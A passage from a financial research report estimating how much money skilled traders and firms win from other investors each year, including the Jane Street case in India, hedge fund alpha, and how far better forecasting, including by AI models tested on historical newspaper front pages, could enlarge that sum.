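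Jane Street disputes these findings. In July 2025 it told its staff that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, which means trading on a gap between the prices of options and shares. Its lawyer later told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier reviews by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

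The tribunal has not yet considered whether Jane Street broke the law. The firm deposited the disputed sum, worth about $503 million in October 2026, and SEBI lifted its trading ban, but Jane Street had not resumed trading in India by early that month. It wants order records that identify the traders on the other side. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), and says its investigation is still under way. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

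Jane Street's counterparties lost the money whether SEBI or the firm wins their dispute, so it belongs in an estimate of what traders took from others. If SEBI is right, about a tenth of the firm's index option profits came from moving a price instead of forecasting it. A total of trading profits can't separate the two, and an AI that made money only by forecasting could not have earned that tenth.

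### Small investors in American options

Individual Americans seem to lose less on options than individual Indians do, though the evidence is older. In *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers*, Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2023) used markers in the trading data to identify orders that brokers had sold to market makers. Individuals preferred cheap options with about a week to run, on which the average bid-ask spread was 12.6% of the price. They lost more than $1 billion between November 2019 and June 2021, and spreads cost them several billion dollars more. Together, these losses come to very roughly $3 billion a year.

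Nearly 90% of the payments brokers received for these orders came from three trading firms: Citadel Securities, Susquehanna and Wolverine. Much of the money therefore went to the kind of firm whose revenue Coalition Greenwich counts, although the firms passed some of it to brokers.

In *Losing is Optional*, De Silva, Smith and So (2023) studied how individual investors trade options before companies announce their earnings. These investors overpaid for options, lost money to wide bid-ask spreads and reacted slowly to the news. They lost 5% to 9% on average, and 10% to 14% when traders expected a big price move.

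Options that expire the same day have since become popular in the United States too. *Retail Traders Love 0DTE Options... But Should They?* (Beckmeyer, Branger and Gayda, 2023) estimated that individuals were losing roughly $350,000 a day on those tied to the S&P 500, or about $90 million a year. That is around 1% of what Indian individuals lost on derivatives. Trading in these options has grown since the study, so losses are probably higher now.

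Trading costs caused most of the shortfall in small investors' returns on ordinary shares. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) followed 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year when the market returned 17.9%, and the most active fifth earned 11.4%. Before commissions and spreads, active and inactive households earned about the same. Commissions have since fallen to zero at many brokers, which benefited small investors at the expense of brokers, not other traders.

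### What institutions pay

Institutions own far more than individuals who trade for themselves, so a small percentage loss on their holdings could outweigh everything above. Kenneth French made the best-known estimate of the cost to all investors, large and small, in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008). He added up the fees, expenses and trading costs people paid to invest in US shares, then subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had held an index fund. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value each year from 1980 to 2006, and was around $100 billion a year by the end of that period.

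French's total is what investors spend trying to beat each other, which is different from the size of the pool. Most of it pays for the attempt, and a fund manager collects fees whether or not the attempt succeeds. If a manager charges 1% and exactly matches the index before fees, the clients fall 1% behind the index, but no trader has won anything from them. The total also leaves out the excess gains that hedge funds pass on to their clients, which are part of the pool.

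His percentage, 0.67%, is also out of date, because the average fee on American stock funds has fallen by more than half since 2006 and index funds hold a much larger share of the money. Applying it to a US stock market worth about $65 trillion would therefore give too high a figure, about $435 billion a year.

Trading costs are a closer measure of what other traders collect. Edelen, Evans and Kadlec (2013), in *Shedding Light on "Invisible" Costs*, estimated these costs for 1,758 American stock funds from changes in the funds' holdings. The costs, which were highest for large orders, averaged 1.44% of assets a year, more than the 1.19% that the funds charged in expenses.

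Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), in *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied nearly $1 trillion of real trades by one large money manager and found costs less than a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested. The manager traded patiently, breaking up its orders and often posting offers instead of accepting other people's. Frazzini and Israel worked at AQR, which sells strategies that look better when trading is cheap. Still, real trades are better evidence than costs inferred from holdings, at least for a manager with a good trading desk.

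Even an accurately measured trading cost overstates what the other side wins. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares that trade at $50.00. Its buying pushes the price up, and it pays $50.10 on average. The price then settles at $50.06.

- Cost to the fund against the starting price: $0.10 × 1 million = $100,000
- Gain to the sellers against the final price: $0.04 × 1 million = $40,000

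The other $60,000 is a lasting rise in the price. It isn't profit for the sellers, because the shares they gave up are now worth $50.06 each. Some of the sellers are also other pension funds, and their gain is a transfer between two institutions, with no professional trader involved.

### Payers who aren't trying to win

Some investors, such as companies that hedge, accept a loss because they want something else from the trade. *Discriminatory Pricing of Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (Hau, Hoffmann, Langfield and Timmer, 2021) used regulatory records to measure what European companies paid banks to fix a future exchange rate. A quarter of clients paid no more than 0.025 cents per euro above the market rate, while another quarter paid at least 0.3 cents. On a €10 million contract, those markups come to $2,500 and $30,000.

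The second company probably loses because it has few banks to choose from or doesn't know what others pay, not because it trades against a better forecaster. A pension fund that buys put options to protect against a crash expects to lose money on them in most years, as a homeowner does on fire insurance. The sellers can suffer enormous losses when prices collapse, so the part of the premium that fairly pays them for that risk is not an excess gain.

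Index funds and institutions with a fixed mix of shares and bonds also lose money when they trade, as described in the first part of the report. The institutions lose up to $16 billion a year by rebalancing. Index funds lose more, but much of that money seems to go to the companies that issue the shares.

Central banks sometimes lose very large amounts. In September 1992, the Bank of England bought pounds that speculators were selling, as the British government tried to keep the currency within Europe's system of fixed exchange rates. The Treasury later put the cost at £3.3 billion. George Soros's fund made about $1 billion betting against the pound. But central banks don't lose reliably enough to be a yearly source of other traders' profits. Takatoshi Ito found that Japan's interventions in the 1990s were profitable because Japan had bought dollars when they were cheap and sold them when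 they were expensive.

### From a few markets to the world

The obvious way to estimate a worldwide figure is to scale up one market's measured loss by the size of the economy. Stockopedia's *Bezzled by Their Blind Spot* calls this "hopeful extrapolation", and uses the Taiwanese study to suggest that US investors gave up $160 billion in 2010. Taking 2.2% of US GDP directly would have given about $330 billion.

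Few countries have ever traded shares as heavily as Taiwan did in the 1990s, so applying its figure of 2.2% of GDP to the whole world gives an absurd result. World GDP is about $117 trillion, which would put losses at $2.6 trillion a year. Removing commissions, taxes and timing losses lowers the figure to 0.6%, which is still about $700 billion.

Individuals in India lost about 0.2% of GDP on derivatives before costs. At the same rate, the worldwide loss would be $240 billion. That is probably also too high, because India has the largest stock derivatives market in the world by volume, according to Outlook Business. At the American rate for options in 2020 and 2021, the worldwide loss would be about $15 billion. Doubling this to allow for shares gives a low estimate of $30 billion.

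The other rows below need bolder assumptions:

- **Active funds.** Assume they hold $30 trillion of shares and that other traders keep 40% of their trading costs, as in the pension fund example. Costs of 1.44% a year give $173 billion. Costs a tenth as high give $17 billion.
- **Companies that hedge currencies.** Currency trading came to about $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, and companies were on one side of perhaps a twentieth of it, or $120 trillion a year. The biggest companies do most of this trading at good prices, so assume an average cost of 1 to 4 basis points.
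- **Index funds and fixed-mix institutions.** The high figure assumes that traders collect all of the $16 billion rebalancing cost plus about a tenth of what index funds lose. The low figure is a guess.

| Who pays | Low, in billions of dollars a year | High |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 30 | 240 |
| Active funds, through trading costs | 17 | 173 |
| Companies hedging currencies | 12 | 48 |
| Index funds and fixed-mix institutions | 5 | 30 |
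| **Total** | **64** | **491** |

Hedge funds' excess gains of $150 billion to $360 billion in 2025, and the roughly $97 billion won by nonbank trading firms, fit within this range only if the true figure is well above the low end. The gains needn't fit exactly, because the table leaves out bonds, cryptocurrencies and most commodities.

It also leaves out slow losses. Suppose a mutual fund sells a share to a hedge fund at a fair-looking price with a tiny spread, and the share then beats the market by 15% over the next nine months. The mutual fund's trading cost was close to zero. Its real loss appears only as a slightly lower return that year, mixed with the results of all its other decisions.

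Losses spread across all investors are almost impossible to see in the data. The world's shares and bonds are worth roughly $250 trillion, so if winning traders took $300 billion a year from everyone who owns them, the owners' returns would fall by about 0.12 percentage points a year. Benchmarks ordinarily differ from one another by more than that. The winners' gains are much easier to measure because the same $300 billion goes to a few thousand firms.

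If the pool were $3 trillion a year, other investors would trail the market by an average of 1.2% before fees. But the funds and pension managers that researchers have studied roughly match their benchmarks before fees or slightly beat them. The losers' returns are therefore good evidence against a pool ten times as large as the winners' reported gains suggest, though they can't show whether the true figure is nearer $200 billion or $500 billion.

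## Adding up the pool without counting profits twice

Hedge funds, nonbank trading firms, banks and commodity houses reported about $1.01 trillion of gains and trading revenue in 2025. That is nearly twice the $545 billion central estimate of the pool given below. Most of the difference comes from rising markets and from bank services that need little trading skill.

Each cell gives low, central and high values, rounded to the nearest $5 billion. Reported hedge fund gains are after fees, while the excess gains are before fees.

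| Winners in 2025, in billions of dollars | Reported gains | Excess gains | Left after pay and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | 543 | 150 / 260 / 360 | 50 / 135 / 215 |
| Private funds the totals miss | unknown | 0 / 30 / 100 | 0 / 15 / 50 |
| Mutual funds and other conventional managers | mostly market return | 10 / 20 / 90 | 5 / 10 / 45 |
| Nonbank trading firms | 114 | 80 / 95 / 110 | 30 / 50 / 75 |
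| Banks | 261 | 75 / 110 / 150 | 20 / 40 / 60 |
| Commodity houses | 92 | 25 / 35 / 45 | 20 / 25 / 35 |
| Overlap between rows | – | −10 / −5 / 0 | −10 / −5 / 0 |
| **Total** | **1,010** | **330 / 545 / 855** | **115 / 270 / 480** |

The excess gains rest on these assumptions, from low to high:

- Hedge funds had a market exposure of 50%, 40% or 30%.
- The hedge fund totals miss no private funds, or about a third as many as the databases missed in 2016, or just as many.
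- Conventional managers won little beyond what mutual funds did, or institutional managers really did beat their benchmarks by 0.86%.
- Trading firms need the large, middle or small deductions for private stakes and market return.
- Half, three quarters or all of banks' $149 billion of market-making revenue counts.
- A quarter, three eighths or half of commodity houses' gross margin comes from better information.

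The commodity margin of $92 billion comes from Oliver Wyman's *The next generation of commodity trading* and replaces the earlier extrapolation. The central value for conventional managers is near the bottom of its range because of *Asset Managers* (Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, 2021), the published version of the study behind the 0.86%. *Asset Managers* lowers the figure to 0.75% and attributes the advantage to factor exposures, meaning that the managers held more of certain broad types of investment that did well, rather than picking individual winners.

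The total would be as low as $330 billion or as high as $855 billion only if the estimates in every row were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about $425 billion to $690 billion. The errors are partly linked, because a mistake about market exposure affects several rows, so $400 billion to $700 billion is a reasonable range.

The last column is rougher. It assumes that hedge fund managers spend two thirds of their fees on pay and other costs, that trading firms keep 40% to 68% of their gains, as the accounts of the largest ones suggest, and that banks keep 30% to 40%. It also assumes that commodity houses keep three quarters and the other two groups keep half. The commodity share is based on McKinsey's *At the threshold of a new era in commodity trading*, which puts the houses' 2025 earnings before interest and tax at $69 billion, though the two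 consultancies may not count the same companies. Pay and profit are also hard to separate when the owner is the trader. Institutional Investor's *Rich List* credits TCI's Chris Hohn with $4.9 billion for 2025, much of which could count as either.

### Three checks on the largest row

Hedge funds supply almost half of the total, and three other sources give some idea of whether $260 billion is about right.

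*Where Have All the Alphas Gone?* combined 1,019 estimates of hedge fund alpha from 74 studies and found that current alpha is close to zero. Such studies mostly use returns after fees. If investors' alpha was zero in 2025, managers won just enough from other traders to cover their fees of about $190 billion.

Ardia and Barras (2024), in *Value Creation in the Hedge Fund Industry*, measured in dollars the excess gains of 2,517 funds between 1994 and 2020. Investors kept 8.8% of these gains, and the rest went to fees. At that ratio, $190 billion in fees implies excess gains of about $210 billion.

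Aurum, an investment firm that selects hedge funds for clients, is more favorable to them. Its *Hedge Fund Deep Dive* (2026) divides ten years of the industry's dollar gains into return on cash (41%), return from market exposure (35%) and alpha (25%). A quarter of $543 billion is $136 billion, and adding back the fees gives about $325 billion.

### Profits that appear in two accounts

Jane Street's stake in the hedge fund Situational Awareness gained about $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026. The fund earned that money for its investors, and Jane Street also counted it as trading revenue. Adding hedge funds' profits to trading firms' revenue would therefore count the gain as about $15 billion, and would count the stake's July loss twice as well.

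Nobody outside these firms knows how much of this there was in 2025, so the $5 billion overlap is a guess. It also has to cover the commodity desks of banks and hedge funds, whose profits the consultancies may have included in their commodity totals too.

Spreads are not counted twice if both sides report their results after trading costs. Suppose a hedge fund wins $1 million from mutual funds and pays $100,000 of it in spreads to a trading firm. The hedge fund reports $900,000 and the trading firm reports $100,000, which add up to the $1 million the mutual funds lost. Using the hedge fund's gain before trading costs would count the spreads twice and make the total $1.1 million.

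The total does need a correction for payments for bank services. Prime services and futures brought in $34.5 billion of the 12 largest banks' $71.5 billion in equities revenue in 2025, according to Coalition Greenwich (2026). Little of that $34.5 billion depends on forecasts, so the table starts from banks' market-making revenue and leaves out prime services.

Rising share prices inflate the reported gains in almost every row, but Aurum's figures show that they affect some hedge funds much more than others. Over ten years, alpha supplied 60% of the gains of multi-strategy funds but only 3% of the gains of "long biased" funds, which mostly own assets and wait for them to rise. Long biased funds held $578 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than multi-strategy funds.

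### Professionals who lose

The table subtracts losses from gains within each group of professionals and leaves out any group that loses overall. If one hedge fund has an excess gain of $10 million and another an excess loss of $6 million, hedge funds contribute $4 million.

Ardia and Barras found that about 30% of hedge funds had excess losses even before fees. The average excess gain of $5.7 million per fund, in year-2000 dollars, already includes those losses. The most successful tenth of funds made at least 40% of the total, so a list of famous winners would give a very misleading picture of the average fund.

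Bank figures don't follow the rule perfectly. Coalition Greenwich's index of the 12 largest banks excludes write-downs, so some of the worst trading losses may not appear in it.

### The same sum for 2022

World shares fell in 2022, and the four reporting groups' combined gains were only about $220 billion, less than a quarter of the 2025 figure. The pool shrank much less. The calculation for hedge funds starts from LCH's estimate that they lost $208 billion after fees:

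- Funds outside the top 20 lost $230 billion, or 8.2% of their capital, which implies capital of $2.8 trillion. Adding about $0.7 trillion for the top 20 gives $3.5 trillion.
- Treasury bills returned about 1.5%, or $52 billion on that capital.
- World shares lost about 18% including dividends, 19.5 percentage points worse than Treasury bills. With a 40% market exposure, that explains a shortfall of $273 billion.
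- Fees were perhaps $75 billion, since few funds outside the largest firms earned big performance fees.
- The excess gain before fees is therefore −$208 billion + $75 billion − $52 billion + $273 billion = $88 billion.

BCG Expand's *Capital Markets & Investment Banking Update H1 2025* (2025) puts banks' combined revenue from trading and investment banking at $197 billion in the first half of 2022 and $221 billion in the first half of 2025. Scaling down banks' excess gains by the ratio of the 2022 figure to the 2025 figure gives about $100 billion.

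Oliver Wyman now says commodity margins in 2025 were 40% below their 2022 peak, which puts the peak at about $153 billion. In its first report on 2022, *Commodity Trading's Most Profitable Year*, the firm said only that margins had passed $100 billion, so consultancies' first estimates can evidently change a lot.

There is no comparable published total for trading firms in 2022. The table assumes revenue of $45 billion, partly because Jane Street made only about a quarter as much in 2023 as in 2025.

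| Central excess gains, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | 90 | 260 |
| Missed funds and conventional managers (unchanged) | 50 | 50 |
| Nonbank trading firms | 40 | 95 |
| Banks | 100 | 110 |
| Commodity houses | 55 | 35 |
| Overlap | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | **330** | **545** |

The pool in 2026 will probably be larger than in 2025, despite the losses in July. The three largest trading firms made around $27 billion in the first quarter, according to Hedgeweek, and even more in the second. Their first-half total, minus Jane Street's July loss, is more than they made in all of 2025.

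Hedge funds also started the year well, returning 8.2% after fees in the first half while world shares rose 8.9%, according to Aurum's mid-year *Hedge Fund Deep Dive* (2026). If Treasury bills returned about 2% and the funds' market exposure was 40%, about 3.4 percentage points of their return were excess, compared with about 2.3 points for the whole of 2025 on Aurum's figures.

Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026) attributes nearly 85% of the alpha of stock-picking long/short funds to a single theme, AI. Some of that alpha could disappear as quickly as Situational Awareness's gains did.

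### The assumption that matters most

The total depends more on hedge funds' market exposure than on anything else. Aurum's figures allow an independent estimate. Over the five years to 2025, hedge funds' returns had a volatility of 3.7%, shares had a volatility of 14.4%, and the correlation between them was 0.86:

exposure = 0.86 × 3.7% ÷ 14.4% = 22%

An exposure of 22% would raise hedge funds' excess gains in 2025 to about $393 billion and the whole pool to about $675 billion. But this method probably understates the true exposure, because some funds own rarely traded assets whose monthly valuations change more slowly than the market. The funds also take risks outside shares, especially in corporate debt, and anyone could have earned the usual reward for those risks.

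Fortunately, the choice makes much less difference over the two years together. A higher assumed exposure lowers the excess gain when shares rise and increases it when they fall. In dollars, the two effects almost cancel:

| Assumed market exposure | Hedge funds' excess gain in 2022, in billions of dollars | In 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | −35 | 393 | 179 |
| 30% | 19 | 335 | 177 |
| 40% | 88 | 262 | 175 |
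| 50% | 156 | 189 | 172 |

So the two-year average of about $175 billion is more reliable than the estimate for either year, but it depends on LCH's figure for 2022. Aurum puts hedge funds' loss that year at only 2.8%, or $98 billion on the same capital, which would raise the average to about $230 billion.

### Why trading firms can profit from turmoil

Volatility helps a market maker because people trade more and it earns a wider spread on each trade. Suppose that on a calm day a firm trades 10 million shares with its customers and earns half a cent on each, or $50,000. It loses $20,000 to informed traders, which leaves $30,000. On a turbulent day, volume doubles to 20 million shares and the firm earns a full cent on each, or $200,000. Even if its losses to informed traders quadruple to $80,000, it makes $120,000.

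If share prices fall 5% that day, the market maker loses little, because it owns almost nothing for long. A hedge fund with $1 billion and a 40% market exposure loses $20 million unless its other positions make up for it.

Turmoil also increases demand for options and other protection. Coalition Greenwich linked the 21.4% rise in the largest banks' equity derivatives revenue in 2025 to volatility. In commodities, the invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed "turbocharged volatility", according to Bloomberg's *Commodity Trading Profits of $95 Billion Set Baseline for Growth* (2025). That volatility brought trading houses by far their most profitable period.

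Hedge funds' results in 2022 show the same divide. Long biased funds lost 13.1% and long/short share funds lost 9.5%, but Aurum's figures show gains of 8.9% for multi-strategy funds, 8.0% for quantitative funds and 5.9% for macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates and currencies. Citadel made a record $16 billion for its clients, according to Fortune's *How Ken Griffin’s Citadel beat the rest of the hedge fund industry* (2023). That was more than 70% of what the top 20 managers made together.

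Volatility doesn't guarantee trading firms a profit, especially now that some hold large positions for weeks or months. In July 2026, Jane Street lost money much as a hedge fund would.

### Comparing the total with the losers' losses

The estimate from the losers' side was $64 billion to $491 billion a year. The central estimate of the winners' total, $545 billion, is above that range, but it includes bonds and commodities, which the losers' table mostly leaves out. Removing the commodity houses' $35 billion, and half of banks' $110 billion as a rough allowance for bonds and interest rates, lowers the winners' total to $455 billion, which is within the range.

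The two estimates agree within their errors, but only because the losers' range is so wide. If the losses in the table were in the middle of that range, around $280 billion, the winners' figure would be $175 billion too high or the table would be missing that much in losses. Missing losses are quite possible, since a loss of this size spread across all investors is too small to see in their returns.

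Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the whole pool. The closest figure covers only hedge funds. HedgeNordic's *Alpha available in hedge fund industry each year is $30 billion* (2006) credits it to a finance professor. Hedge funds managed roughly $1.2 trillion at the time, so $30 billion was about 2.5% of their capital. Ardia and Barras's averages, $5.7 million a year for a fund with $226 million, give the same percentage.

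At 2.5%, hedge funds would win about $110 billion a year on the $4.3 trillion they manage today, which is within the earlier estimate of $100 billion to $150 billion for a typical year. With the other rows unchanged, the pool would be about $395 billion.

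## How far better forecasts could enlarge or shrink the pool

The main objection to treating the central estimate of $545 billion for 2025 as a limit is that it counts only what today's traders won. Most changes in share prices surprise nearly everyone, so an agent that predicted more of them could collect gains that nobody collects now. In theory, these gains total about $18 trillion a year in shares alone. An agent placing large orders could capture only a small part of that, and if it won too much, it would drive away the people it was winning from.

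### The gains on paper

The $18 trillion is the total amount by which winning shares beat the index in a year. The sum goes like this:

1. The world's listed shares were worth $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026).
2. A share's relative return is its own return minus the index's. Assume that relative returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 30% a year.
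3. On a normal curve, the average distance from the middle is 0.8 standard deviations, or 24%.
4. The index is the average of all shares, weighted by value, so the winners' leads and the losers' shortfalls are equal. Each side accounts for half of the 24%, or 12% of the market's value.
5. 12% × $152 trillion = about $18 trillion.

In the invented market of Alder and Birch, the same calculation gives $20, because Alder was worth $200 and beat the index by ten percentage points. Ana won $8 of that, and to win all $20 she would have had to own every Alder share and no Birch shares. Likewise, an agent could collect the full $18 trillion only by owning every share that was about to beat the index, and those shares were worth roughly $76 trillion.

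The size of the market makes little difference to the result. IANS (2026) reported in December that US shares were worth $79.7 trillion, or 50.1% of the world total. That implies a total of $159 trillion and a paper gain of $19 trillion.

The assumed 30% spread matters more. Morningstar's *Dispersion as a Gauge of Market Regime* measured the spread of US share returns over three-month periods from 2002 to 2025, converted to yearly rates. The spread was 15% to 25% in calm periods and peaked at 111% in June 2009, after the financial crisis. A spread of 20% would lower the paper gain to $12 trillion. But S&P Dow Jones Indices' *2026 será o ano da seleção de ações?* (2026) reports that option prices in January 2026 implied a spread of about 34% over the following month, so 30% is reasonable for recent markets.

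The normal curve is also only a rough fit. Flaherty (2026) reported in *Stocks, Sectors and Success?* that just 30% of the shares in the S&P 500 beat the index in 2025, whereas about half would do so under a normal curve. If extreme returns are more common than under a normal curve, the same 30% spread produces a smaller total. One standard curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives $14.5 trillion.

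Other markets would add to the paper gain:

- **Bonds.** SIFMA (2026) put the world's bonds at $160.7 trillion, so a spread of 5% in their relative returns would add about $3 trillion.
- **Currencies.** Two traders can write a currency contract of any size, and foreseeing a 10% move is worth $100 billion on each trillion dollars of contracts.
- **Timing the whole market.** Selling all shares before a 20% fall and buying them back afterwards would save $30 trillion, but most years contain no such fall.

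The paper gain also grows without limit as the forecaster trades more often. If price changes in different periods are independent, a 30% spread over a year means a 15% spread over a quarter. Someone who picked the winners again each quarter would gain 6% four times, or about $36 trillion. Someone who picked them every day would gain nearly $290 trillion, almost twice the value of all the shares. Trading costs make such gains impossible over very short periods, which is why the omniscient trader with ten-second foresight made only $21.3 billion. So the $18 trillion reflects how much prices move in a year, and is a poor guide to how much of that movement anyone could foresee.

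### How wrong prices are

Some price changes come from events nobody could have predicted, such as a factory fire. Others correct a mistake in the earlier price that a better analyst could have spotted at the time.

A wide spread of stock returns gives professional investors more to win, but it doesn't make the winners easy to pick. In 2025 the spread of returns in the S&P 500 was above average, yet 79% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the index, up from 65% in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). Fees and the small number of winning companies explain part of this underperformance.

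The best-known guess about the size of pricing mistakes comes from the economist Fischer Black. In *Noise* (1986), he proposed calling a market efficient if the price is "more than half of value and less than twice value". He thought that at least 90% of markets met this standard at least 90% of the time. He chose the factor of two by intuition and called it arbitrary. He meant it as an outer limit for ordinary mistakes and didn't claim that a typical price is wrong by that much.

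*Black was right* (Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on share indexes, bonds, currencies and commodities, using some price records that go back two centuries. The researchers work at Capital Fund Management, a hedge fund firm that could profit from pricing mistakes. Prices tended to keep moving in the same direction for months and then reverse over several years. A simple model fitted to these patterns suggested that prices are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, though the researchers warned against taking the exact figure too seriously.

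The same model gives a rough value for knowing what everything is truly worth. The model has two versions, one fitted to futures prices since 1960 and the other to the longer records. The calculation below makes the big assumption that individual shares behave like the markets in the study.

| | Longer records | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pricing error (standard deviation) | 35% | 50% |
| Average error, at 0.8 standard deviations | 28% | 40% |
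| Part of the error that disappears each year | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Average yearly correction | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Half of that, for the underpriced shares | 1.75% | 1.25% |
| Gain on $152 trillion of shares | $2.7 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

An agent that knew every share's true value could therefore gain perhaps $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, or about a tenth to a sixth of the $18 trillion, before allowing for the effect of its own trades on prices. It could gain more if it could also predict some of the coming news.

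### What a large buyer could collect

Large orders move prices, which limits even the perfectly informed insider in Kyle's model.

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) show how the gain changes with the trader's size. They simulated trading in ten large US companies, one at a time, and calibrated the behavior of other investors to real data. Their ideal trader understands exactly how prices form, including its own effect on them. The last column applies this trader's returns to a company worth $100 billion.

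| Trader's capital, as a share of the company's value | Return per period | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | $46 million |
| 5% | 2.9% | $143 million |
| 10% | 2.2% | $219 million |

Ten times as much capital earned less than five times as much money. At a constant 4.6% return, the largest trader would have made $465 million, but it made about 47% of that. The middle trader made about 62% of what it would have made at the same return. Part of each gain was interest on cash, so the gains from trading itself grew even more slowly.

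Owners would also become less willing to sell. Suppose an agent has bought shares in 200 companies, and nearly all of those shares have soared. When it starts buying shares in another company, any owner who recognizes the buyer will want far more than the current price. The agent could hide for a while by splitting its orders among many brokers. But in the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it, and large investment managers must publish many of their holdings every quarter.

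Even with perfect foresight and no effect on prices, an agent that kept its stake in every future winner at 5% would collect only 5% of $18 trillion, or $900 billion.

Disclosure can help an agent that has finished buying, because imitators then push the price up. Some investors already publish their research after taking a position for this reason. Black noted that when a price strays far from value, informed traders may also start mergers or buyouts, which can correct the price sooner. A famous agent might therefore profit quickly from a bet that would otherwise pay off slowly, though sellers would be more careful the next time.

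Without such help, slow bets are risky even when they are right. Suppose a share costs $150 and the agent knows it is worth $100. It sells the share short, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If an eighth of the error disappears in a year, the agent expects to make about $6. But if the share's yearly volatility is 20%, an ordinary swing over the year is $30 in either direction. Spreading the money across thousands of such bets would remove much of the risk, unless the errors were linked. Lenders might also demand their money back before the prices corrected, as Situational Awareness's banks did in July 2026.

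### When the losers leave

An agent that wins more also makes trading more expensive for everyone else, because market makers widen their spreads. Some noise traders then trade less or stop. Black pointed out that informed trading falls too, because informed traders deal mainly with noise traders.

Suppose noise traders would trade 1,500 shares a day if trading were free, and 500 fewer for every dollar it costs them per share.

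| Noise traders' loss per share | Shares traded | Total loss, which is the pool |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1,250 | $625 |
| $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1.50 | 750 | $1,125 |
| $2.00 | 500 | $1,000 |
| $2.50 | 250 | $625 |

If the loss is $1.00 a share today, better forecasts can enlarge this pool by at most an eighth. Once the loss exceeds $1.50 a share, taking more from each trade shrinks the pool. A single dominant agent might notice this and take less to keep people trading.

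Real traders respond to losses in different ways. Many Indian options traders kept going after losing money two years in a row, so people who trade as a form of gambling may tolerate heavy losses. Pension funds can more easily switch to index funds and trade less. Taking an extra $1 trillion a year from the world's shareholders would lower their returns by about 0.7 percentage points, which would give pension funds more reason to switch.

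Rivals would leave the market too. If a hedge fund closes because the agent keeps beating it to the same trades, the agent gets the profits the fund would have made, but the pool doesn't grow. If the fund was one of the roughly 30% with excess losses before fees, the agent loses a source of profit.

Accurate trading also removes the pricing errors it profits from. Once the agent had corrected errors that took ten years to build up, it could profit only from new ones, so its first few years might be much more profitable than later ones.

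### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

The writer Nassim Taleb once suggested that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust within a year. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a test of this idea that the investment firm Elm Wealth ran in November 2023. The firm gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each and showed them front pages of the Wall Street Journal with the market prices blacked out. They could bet for or against US shares and 30-year government bonds, with borrowed money if they wished, at prices from before the news came out.

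The test covered 15 days between 2008 and 2022, most of which had employment reports or announcements from the US central bank. The players predicted the direction correctly on 51.5% of their trades. On average they finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2%, and 16% lost everything. About a fifth of the players reached the $100 cap Elm Wealth set on payouts, so the average understates what the best players won.

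Five experienced traders did much better, with 63% of their predictions correct. They skipped about a third of the opportunities, bet heavily on others, and finished with an average of 2.3 times their starting money. The sample was tiny, and Elm Wealth had chosen unusually successful traders.

Criminals ran a version of this experiment with real money when hackers stole companies' earnings announcements from newswire services and sold them to traders before publication. According to Elm Wealth, the traders made a decent return until the authorities caught them. But only about a third of their trades were in the shares that rose or fell most, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. This suggests that knowing what a company will announce isn't enough to reliably predict how other investors will react.

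Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) repeated the game with AI models. Each model started with $1 million in play money and played the same 15 days ten times.

| Model | Correct predictions | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | $3.34 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | $2.76 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | $2.59 million |
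| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | $0.53 million |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | $0.49 million |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right more often than standard GPT-5 but lost almost half its money because it bet too much. Its average daily return was 8.3%, with a volatility of 53.3%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the square of the volatility, which here comes to a loss of about 6% a day. When Elm Wealth told the model to consider the firm's book on bet sizing, it made much smaller bets. Its accuracy barely changed, but it finished up 30%.

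These results don't establish that the best AI models beat expert traders. The test had only 30 predictions, so the gap between 68% and 63% could easily be chance, and repeating the same days adds little new evidence. The models may also have drawn on training data about what markets did on those days, although Elm Wealth told them not to use market data and monitored the reasoning of all but Grok. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so newer models might do better.

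The game also had no price impact. If Claude Opus 4.7 could multiply its money by 3.3 every 15 trading days, $1 million would grow to more than the value of all the world's shares within a year. In a real market, its orders would move prices so much that most of the gain would disappear long before that.

### AI traders in model markets

Gufler and his co-authors also tested AI traders that started with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error. A single AI with capital worth 1% of the company earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the ideal trader. With capital worth 10%, it roughly broke even, because it hadn't learned to account properly for its effect on prices.

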